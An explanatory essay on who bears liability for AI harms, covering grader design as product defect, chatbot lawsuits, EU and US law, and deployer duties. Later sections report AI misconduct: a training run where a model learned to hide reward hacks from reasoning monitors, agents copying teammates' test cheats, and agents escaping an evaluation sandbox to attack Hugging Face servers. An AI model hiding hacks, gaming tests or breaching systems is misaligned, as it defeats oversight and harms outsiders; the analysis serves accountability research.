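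Developers might object that nobody can do this kind of analysis on a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual arguments about alternative designs may not fit such models, because no programmer coded any particular answer. It quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another.

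The plaintiff doesn't have to explain why the model produced a particular word. Doctors can show that a drug causes strokes by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't, before anyone understands the mechanism. Experts can make the same kind of comparison between two sets of models trained with different graders. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when a behavior has misgeneralized, because the experts may not know which part of the training to change. In California, opacity could also hurt the developer, which has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

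### A grader that worked and one wrongly built

In the invented case, the grader did what its designers told it to do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the grader did not. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning, the notes it writes before it answers. Developers read those notes to catch misbehavior, so they want the model to be open in them.

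*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

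If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the silent hacks among them rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would then have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. But suppose a company sold a model trained with the same mistake, and somebody was injured by a hack the model had learned to hide. Whether that would be a manufacturing defect matters because a plaintiff who can prove a departure from the intended design doesn't have to show an alternative design or weigh risks against benefits.

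The number of units affected doesn't decide whether a flaw is a manufacturing defect. Manufacturing defects usually affect only a few units, while every copy of a model has the same flaw and matches the original that the company approved, so a software bug looks more like a design defect. But if a factory puts the wrong ingredient into a year's supply of a medicine, every pill departs from the formula even though the pills all match each other. Similarly, the copies of a model trained with a misplaced penalty can all match and still depart from the intended design.

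It is hard to decide what counts as the intended design, but the most sensible reference is the developer's written plan for the grader, including its signals, their weights, and the parts of the model's output that each one scores. Defining the design as "a helpful and honest chatbot" would make every bad answer a manufacturing defect, while defining it as "whatever comes out of training" would mean there are no such defects. Judged against the written plan, Google's mistake resembles a manufacturing defect, but the approval weight of 0.4 does not, because the developer chose it.

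A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI's Model Spec was the intended design, since it discouraged sycophancy, but the Model Spec is closer to a goal than a blueprint. Carmakers intend their cars not to catch fire, but a car that burns because its designers put the fuel tank in a bad place still has a design defect.

Suppose the developer in the invented case had approved a weight of 0.2, but an engineer typed 0.4 by mistake. The user could prove the departure from the intended design with the plan and the settings file. Causation would be harder to prove, because the comparison would be with the chatbot the developer meant to build, which would have agreed 12 times in 100. On the earlier figures, that chatbot would have had only a 40% chance of keeping this user on the pills, against 55% for one trained without approval on medical questions. The user should therefore also argue that the intended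 design was defective.

The slip also changes whom to blame. The investigators would look more at whoever should have checked the settings and less at whoever decided how much approval should count.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

Most public information about defective chatbots comes from complaints, which contain one side's allegations. Courts have decided much less.

The most important ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service and that its output was speech that users had a right to receive. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. According to National Law Review, the judge treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features, and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech.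 Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that such a ruling is limited because strict liability covers design defects but not ideas or expression.

The ruling assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia's family and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

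A claim about a grader fits the limit fairly well. The chatbot's advice to stop taking pills is expression, but the claim is about a weight of 0.4, which is a number in a settings file. The developer would answer that the weight affects only what the chatbot says, so suing over the number is indirectly suing over the words. That argument has some merit, but nobody at the company believed that heart patients should give up their blood thinners, so a safer grader would not suppress any view that the developer wanted to express.

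The allegations in the best-known case against OpenAI have not yet been proven. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), includes strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts and was "functioning exactly as designed" when it did. They blame several features of GPT-4o, including a memory that stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, and heightened sycophancy. They also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short before releasing the model in May 2024. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues, among other things, that Adam misused the product.

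"Exactly as designed" describes a design defect, so the Raines will probably need to show that the design was bad, not that OpenAI built it wrongly. Adam died on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI rolled out the update that added thumbs-up ratings to its reward, so that update is very unlikely to have contributed to his death. If the Raines want to blame a reward, they need evidence about the graders OpenAI used earlier, and its published account of the April update provides little.

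In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) found the cases complex and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it allege nearly the same design features as the Raines, partly in the same words. The similarity may reflect a common flaw or lawyers who work together, and the order did not decide either question.

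OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to defer to the state cases by dismissing or pausing the federal suit over the man who killed his mother. Seeborg refused in April 2026, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. OpenAI might have known about a risk to users without knowing about a risk to the people around them.

Neither ruling settled whether ChatGPT is a product. In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls it "a software-based service", and if the courts agree, the strict liability claims will probably fail. The negligence claims could still continue, so *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* goes too far when it predicts that the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product would decide the litigation.

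OpenAI's position is reasonable, because its customers use ChatGPT over the internet, never receive a copy, and may find it changed the next month. A California court dismissed a design claim against Meta in 2023 because it considered Facebook more like a service. That same year, though, a federal court in California examined each challenged feature of several social media platforms separately to see whether it resembled a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as still undecided about such features. A California jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube rested on negligence.

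Sharkey points out that courts created the exception for services largely to protect professionals, such as doctors and architects, who use their judgment on behalf of a client. No human at OpenAI exercises judgment about an individual answer. Sharkey would treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale, but scale alone seems a weak reason, since a hospital chain can also harm many people. A better reason is that the developer settles the design in advance and gives everyone the same one, so a court can compare it with an alternative. That would be hard to do with a doctor's judgment about one patient.

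Newer suits will test these arguments. In one that resembles the invented case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In another, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That argument works better against a negligence claim than against a design claim, in which jurors weigh a design's dangers across all its users.

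On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states list dangerous medical advice among the harms, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

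The states are using sycophancy differently from the plaintiffs in *Raine*. In a design claim, sycophancy is the flaw, whether or not anybody wanted it. The states are using it to show what OpenAI was trying to do. A reward for thumbs-up ratings is weak evidence of that, because a developer might add one to learn which answers are bad. However, a state that can prove a false safety claim doesn't have to show that a better grader was available.

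### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has already settled the argument about services, because its revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it includes AI systems, although Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional gives the impression that European liability rules leave them out. The European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. The revised directive exempts free and open-source software only when somebody develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity.

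Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but people may be entitled to expect more than they do expect, so a company could not lower the standard just by getting everyone used to flattery. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. A product isn't defective merely because the company later sells a better one, so an improved grader in the next version would not by itself prove a defect.

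Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls the product through updates can't escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect. If an update changes the product substantially, the law may treat the result as newly placed on the market. Retraining an old chatbot with a new grader in 2027 could therefore bring it under the new rules. American law has a milder rule. Sharkey notes that a seller may have to warn people about serious dangers it discovers, or should discover, after the sale.

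The rules on evidence would most help the user in the invented case. If the user lived in France, they would first need enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and the results of sending the same message to the app a hundred times. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective.

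A developer might instead hand over material so technical that the user could not realistically prove anything with it. If the user could still show that a defect was likely, the court would presume one. Once a defect was established, the court would also presume that it caused any injury typical of such a defect, and a stroke is a typical result of stopping a blood thinner. The developer could rebut the presumption of causation by showing that the user would have stopped anyway. In most American courts, a 40% chance that the user would otherwise have stayed on the pills would be too low for the user to win. In France, the developer would have to produce the evidence that the chatbot made no difference.

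These presumptions are a sensible way to decide who pays when the company holds all the records, but they are a poor basis for blame because a court can presume a defect that nobody has found. An investigator should still run the tests if the records exist.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data, but not purely financial losses. A manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defense. The defense would be hard to use for sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues had documented by 2023.

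### The AI LEAD Act and the case against liability

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and state attorneys general could sue developers in federal court for claims including defective design and failure to warn. A plaintiff with a design claim would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which would still require comparing graders. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. If Congress passed it, OpenAI could no longer defeat a federal claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

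Ball is wary of extending liability in this way. Many innovative industries in the United States have had some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers. Software companies have grown quickly while disclaiming nearly all liability in their contracts, and Ball fears that tort law could stop this growth. Ball compares tort litigation to a casino, in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. Judges, juries and scholars built most of strict liability, so AI companies could face it without any legislature voting for it.

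Ball nevertheless doubts that software's protection can last and offers alternatives. A regulator could set standards, or an industry body could publish best practices, and companies that followed them would be shielded from liability. Ball also proposes that AI systems on both sides negotiate a contract for each commercial use, guaranteeing compensation in return for protection from tort claims. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital, because less can go wrong.

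The history is less one-sided than Ball's examples suggest. Sharkey describes how courts expanded liability in response to cars and then to mass-produced goods, and both industries flourished. A reader of Ball's essay objected that a contract does little for an injured person who never made one with the developer. Ball's contracts could include money for such people, but those people would have had no say in the amount.

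Contracts would not help the user in the hypothetical case much either. To judge a fair price for the risk, the user would need to know how much weight the developer had given approval in a grader the user had never heard of. Ball would require developers to publish basic information about their models and hopes that independent evaluators will test the models. An individual patient using a phone probably could not make good use of that information, though a hospital could.

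Protection for companies that follow best practices is a more promising compromise, since developers would know what they had to do. Its weakness is that someone has to identify the right practices first. A list written in early 2025 might well have left out a sycophancy test, as OpenAI's own launch review did, and a company that followed the list would have been protected even if its model's sycophancy harmed users. Sharkey similarly points out that regulators approve drugs using the evidence available at the time, and that patients' lawsuits later uncover hazards the trials missed.

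## Judging deployers and users

The app company in the invented case never saw the grader and could not have changed it. But it made most of the decisions about how the chatbot's advice reached a heart patient, starting with the decision to offer a general chatbot as a source of health advice.

### What a deployer controls

Suppose the investigators find this:

| Decision | What the app company did | What it could have done |
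|---|---|---|
| Use | Let the chatbot answer any health question | Limited it to appointments and general information |
| Audience | Let anyone sign up | Asked new users whether they took prescription medicines |
| Instructions | Wrote a system prompt that did not mention medicines | Told the chatbot to refer questions about medicines to a doctor |
| Safeguards | Sent every answer straight to the user | Held back answers that endorsed stopping a medicine |
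| Warnings | Gave none | Put a warning beside every answer about medicines |
| Monitoring | Read no conversations after the launch | Checked a sample of medical answers each week |
| Withdrawal | Had no way to switch off a single topic | Built one before the launch |

How much care a deployer owes depends partly on how well its users can protect themselves. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI. The app's users were in between, because they knew they were talking to a chatbot but not that its training had rewarded agreement.

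The app company's blame depends on whether it knew, or had reason to know, that the chatbot agreed too readily. It could have found out by testing, without knowing the approval weight. If the chatbot agreed 36 times in 100, a tester who sent it the user's message ten times had a 99% chance of seeing at least one agreeing answer. The tester only had to think of writing as a patient who wants to stop a medicine, which is an ordinary thing to ask a health app about. If the chatbot had agreed only 3 times in 100, ten attempts would have had about a 25% chance of exposing the problem, and a company that tested and found nothing would have a good excuse until the first credible complaint.

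The investigators should also ask whether the deployer changed the model or removed safeguards. Suppose the developer had supplied default instructions telling the model to refer medicine questions to a doctor, and the app company deleted them because users found them annoying. Sending the message with and without those instructions would show how much difference the deletion made. If the company had instead trained the model further on its own users' conversations, it would be a developer for that part of the training, and the investigators should examine its data and grader as they would any other developer's.

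A deployer can also add a grader without training the model. Suppose the app company tries two system prompts, one telling the chatbot to be cautious and one telling it to be supportive. It keeps the supportive one because 46% of users return the following week, against 40% with the other. The model's internal numbers haven't changed, but the company has scored the chatbot's behavior by engagement and kept the prompt that scored higher. If that prompt also makes the chatbot agree more often with patients who are wrong, the company used its own score to select for that too, so it has little basis for blaming the developer's approval score.

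### A company answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

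Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another.

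The app company would therefore do badly if it argued that the advice was the model's and not its own. It might do better than Air Canada if it blamed the customer, because a patient has good reason to trust the leaflet in the pill box over an app on a question about those pills. Air Canada's customer had no similar reason to trust the correct fare policy over the wrong one, since both were on the company's website.

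*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind that followed a script. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless, but it did not learn who built the chatbot or why it gave that answer. The decision is useful against a deployer that denies responsibility for its chatbot, but it gives no guidance on how a deployer and a developer should share the blame.

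### A vendor as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a software vendor is trying to shift responsibility to its customers, much as Air Canada tried to shift it to its chatbot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

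Federal employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could plausibly be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the plaintiff pursue claims that Workday's tools had a discriminatory effect. It also noted that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring, so a ruling against Workday would not clear its customers.

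An agent normally works under someone else's control. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers have a right of control over Workday, even though they can't inspect its decision rules, because they can end the contract, turn features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if its software takes part in the decision, for example by scoring applicants, but not if the vendor only supplies a database.

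The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group of older applicants to sue together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of the newer claims is that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

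On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little by itself, because most job applications fail at any employer. A more useful comparison would show whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

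The age claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to AI. As HR Dive reports, two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but hurt older people more.

Even a win for Mobley would not transfer neatly to the health app, because the agency theory depends on the wording of employment statutes, but the reasoning still helps. The developer's model wrote every word of the advice about the pills, so the developer can't plausibly claim it only supplied a passive tool, and the app company can't escape responsibility by saying it delegated the writing. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, similarly warns employers that they remain likely targets whatever happens to Workday. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 makes this explicit by barring employers from using AI as a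 defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Deployers of many agents

Companies increasingly deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, in teams whose members can read each other's work. Deployers have a new risk to watch for, because agents that behave well alone may copy a teammate that cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

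The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted each one.

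Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When teams shared a record, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To separate the effect of the cheat from the effect of its label, Vaid showed agents the same code and changed only how the record labeled it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

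Catching cheats did not prevent more cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. A deployer that judged its system by the reviewer's success rate would think it was nearly perfect.

Several of the things Vaid varied are things a deployer decides:

| Change to the system | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
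|---|---|---|
| Saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat in view | 6% | 44% |
| Posting an honest agent's warning in the team chat, when the cheat has no label | 64% | 21% |
| Having honest agents post warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

How well warnings worked depended heavily on their timing. When the record already labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before any work is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record also seems sensible, but nobody has tested it.

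In the networks, each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap may overstate how much cheating spread between neighbors, because each network worked on one problem at a time and some problems may have made all the agents in a network more likely to cheat. The experiments that changed a single label are better evidence.

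A deployer should not assume that its agents will behave like these. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, the researcher usually planted the first cheat, and cheating was the only way to pass. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. But a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

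The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. But not every Claude model is a safe choice. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A deployer should test the model it plans to use in the kind of team it plans to run.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the developer had trained the same model whether it cheated 7% of the time or 94%. The developer may deserve blame for a model that follows bad examples so readily. But whoever writes the acceptance rule and keeps the shared record has built a grader, even if they think of it as a filing system. If the health app company ran a team of agents that shared a file of answers marked "the user liked this", answers praising users for stopping a medicine might spread through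 the file. Vaid's experiments don't show that this would happen, but a careful deployer would check.

### Users who ignore warnings or break the rules

The user in the invented case asked an honest question, but a jury could reasonably assign them some fault for ignoring a leaflet that told them to see a doctor first. The chatbot, though, praised their decision after they said they felt fine, which gave them a reason to think the leaflet's general advice didn't apply to them. Ignoring a warning displayed beside the answer would be harder to excuse. A warning in the terms of service would add little to the user's fault, because hardly anyone reads those terms.

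A warning also does not excuse a bad design. The American Law Institute holds that a manufacturer that can reasonably design a serious danger out of a product should do so instead of warning people about it.

In a November 2025 filing in the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). Gizmodo compared the filing with replies that ChatGPT allegedly gave, including one that invited Adam to treat the chat as the first place where someone really saw him.

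OpenAI's terms record what a user promised the company, but they don't prove that the company could not have foreseen the harm. They may be evidence that it could have, since a company that prohibits a particular use evidently expects some people to attempt it. American courts generally expect manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, so carmakers can't ignore crashes just because the law requires people to drive carefully.

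This reply is particularly strong for minors and people in crisis. A parental consent rule protects very few teenagers if nobody checks ages, and courts usually judge a child's carelessness by the standard of a child of similar age and experience. A person considering suicide cannot be expected to protect themselves from a chatbot that encourages it. A developer with hundreds of millions of users knows that some will be in that state every day, so a reasonable one would design for them.

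OpenAI still has serious arguments. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. A company also has less chance to prevent harm when a user spends weeks inventing cover stories to get past a safeguard than when the user simply asks. Repeated advice to get help is evidence of some care, although it can't make up for encouragement given in the same conversations.

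Investigators can test part of a misuse defense by sending the model the same messages without the trick that broke the rules. If it gives the harmful answer anyway, the violation made no difference. If it gives the answer only after the trick, they should use the original grader to score both that answer and a refusal, leaving the trick in the conversation. If the harmful answer scores higher, the grader rewarded giving in to the trick, and some of the responsibility shifts back to its designers. Edelson's phrase "programmed to act" is a claim about training that only this kind of evidence could establish.

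### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone partly from the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do it with confusing information. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish warns that in an automated system the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

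Suppose the app company had hired a pharmacist to review the chatbot's medical answers, and the pharmacist had approved the one about the blood thinner. Investigators could trace the approval to the pharmacist, and the company could dismiss them. But if the pharmacist had to review 2,000 answers in an eight-hour shift, they had about 14 seconds for each. Whoever set that workload made the review almost useless, and probably made the company feel safer than it was.

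Before blaming the person closest to the harm, investigators should find out what that person could see, how long they had, and whether they had the authority to stop the system. The same applies to the recruiters in *Mobley*. A recruiter who sees only the top 20 of 1,000 ranked applicants has not meaningfully decided to reject the other 980, though Workday may be right that the recruiters made the decisions.

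Operators can still be at fault, even if Elish's warning is right. The pharmacist would deserve a good deal of blame if they had plenty of time and approved answers without reading them.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) argues that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, so he would worry less about who behaved badly. He also argues that user errors are often design problems. He tells of a military plane that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land. People blamed the pilots, but a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever fixed the problem.

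Wentworth argues that manufacturers should usually pay for misuse, including deliberate misuse, for three reasons. First, any large enough group of users will include some who are careless or malicious, so only a change in design can prevent misuse across the whole group. Second, a company held liable can still pay for the harm and carry on if its product does more good than harm. Third, the parties could in theory bargain their way to the best precautions whoever was liable, but bargaining is expensive in practice, so the law should start by holding liable the party best able to act.

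Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first is that malice differs from carelessness, because a malicious user can easily refrain from causing harm, while a designer must outwit someone who keeps adapting. Wentworth partly accepted this and suggested that the manufacturer should pay the victim and then recover the money from the wrongdoer. The second is that the victim, who is closest to the harm, can often prevent it most easily.

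In the invented case, the victim could easily have prevented the harm by phoning a pharmacist. But making users bear the loss would hardly lead more of them to call. Somebody who risks a stroke by stopping a medicine already has a stronger reason to be careful than any court could give them, and the leaflet already contained instructions on what to do.

That leaves the three companies. The earlier figures for a million users, with all three careless at the start and each injury costing $1 million, give this comparison:

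| Company that becomes careful | Cost | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.5 million | 9 of 10 | $167,000 | $7.5 million |
| Supplier | $1 million | 5 of 10 | $200,000 | $4 million |
| App company | $0.5 million | 4 of 10 | $125,000 | $3.5 million |

The best result comes when the developer and the app company are both careful, which costs $2 million and prevents every injury that care can prevent. A simple reading of Wentworth's principle would make the app company pay for everything, because its precaution is the cheapest, both in total and per injury prevented. But if only the app company is careful, six people are still injured.

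If the app company alone were liable, it would struggle to arrange for the developer to fix the grader, even by paying the $1.5 million itself. It can't inspect the grader, and it may be one of hundreds of customers who would all benefit from the repair and prefer that someone else pay. If the developer alone were liable, it could fix the grader and make a medical warning a condition of using its model. That bargain is much easier, which is a reason to start with the developer even though the app company's precaution is cheaper.

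However, each company should be held responsible for the precautions it could have taken. If the developer paid for everything, the app company would have little reason to add a warning unless the contract required one and somebody checked. The app company also deserves some of the blame, because it could have discovered the danger with ten test messages and removed much of it with a sentence in the system prompt.

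## Assigning blame for harm during training and testing

A model can also harm people while its developer is still training or testing it. Most product liability rules don't apply then, because nobody has sold anything. No app company shares the blame, nor does a user who ignored the warnings. Whoever runs the test is operating the model, like a carmaker whose engineers drive a prototype on a public road, and the victims are outsiders who never agreed to take part.

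### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a benchmark from outside researchers. Each of its 898 tasks gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, since those would have spoiled the measurement. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

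Agents got online anyway and set up a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already selling.

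According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which lists about 17,600 actions by the attackers. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

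The agents were inside Hugging Face's servers from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own, shut the agents out, and announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and only because agents had moved on to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

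### Did the grader reward the attack?

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation when it disclosed the incident on July 21. But within hours of setting up their board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. METR instead thinks they mostly wanted information from Hugging Face about how the test scored them, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate.

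METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's later account partly supports the model's findings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many agents kept attacking because of what they thought the scorer required, even though they had found the right flag days earlier.

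The agents' instructions said they would fail if they used any weakness except the intended one. Some had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. They expected OpenAI's scorer to include that check, but it looked only at the flag. For an agent with an impossible task, the possible results were therefore these:

| What the agent does | OpenAI's actual scorer | The scorer the agents expected |
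|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports that the task is impossible | Fail | Fail |
| Submits the flag it worked out by cheating | Pass | Fail |
| Attacks Hugging Face, learns nothing, and submits the same flag | Pass | Fail |
| Attacks Hugging Face, learns how to disguise the cheat, and submits the flag | Pass | Pass |

If the agents attacked Hugging Face to get answers, they were responding fairly directly to the grader, which rewarded a correct flag wherever it came from. Whoever left out the check on how agents got their flags would then deserve much of the blame. If the agents attacked to learn about the scorer, they were responding to a grader that OpenAI wasn't using. The real grader gave a higher score for cheating than for honesty, but it gave an agent no more for attacking Hugging Face than for submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI says the whole effort did not improve the agents'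 scores.

The motive also affects the remedy. Adding the missing check would make stolen answers worthless, but it would make the last column of the table true, and agents looking for a disguise would have the same reason to keep looking. A better fix is to give credit for the first row. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping.

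The benchmark's creators bear very little of the blame. They accidentally wrote the impossible tasks, and they estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, but they had no part in running OpenAI's test. OpenAI chose to use a scorer that lacked their check, and it could see from its own results which tasks no model could solve.

### The graders that came earlier

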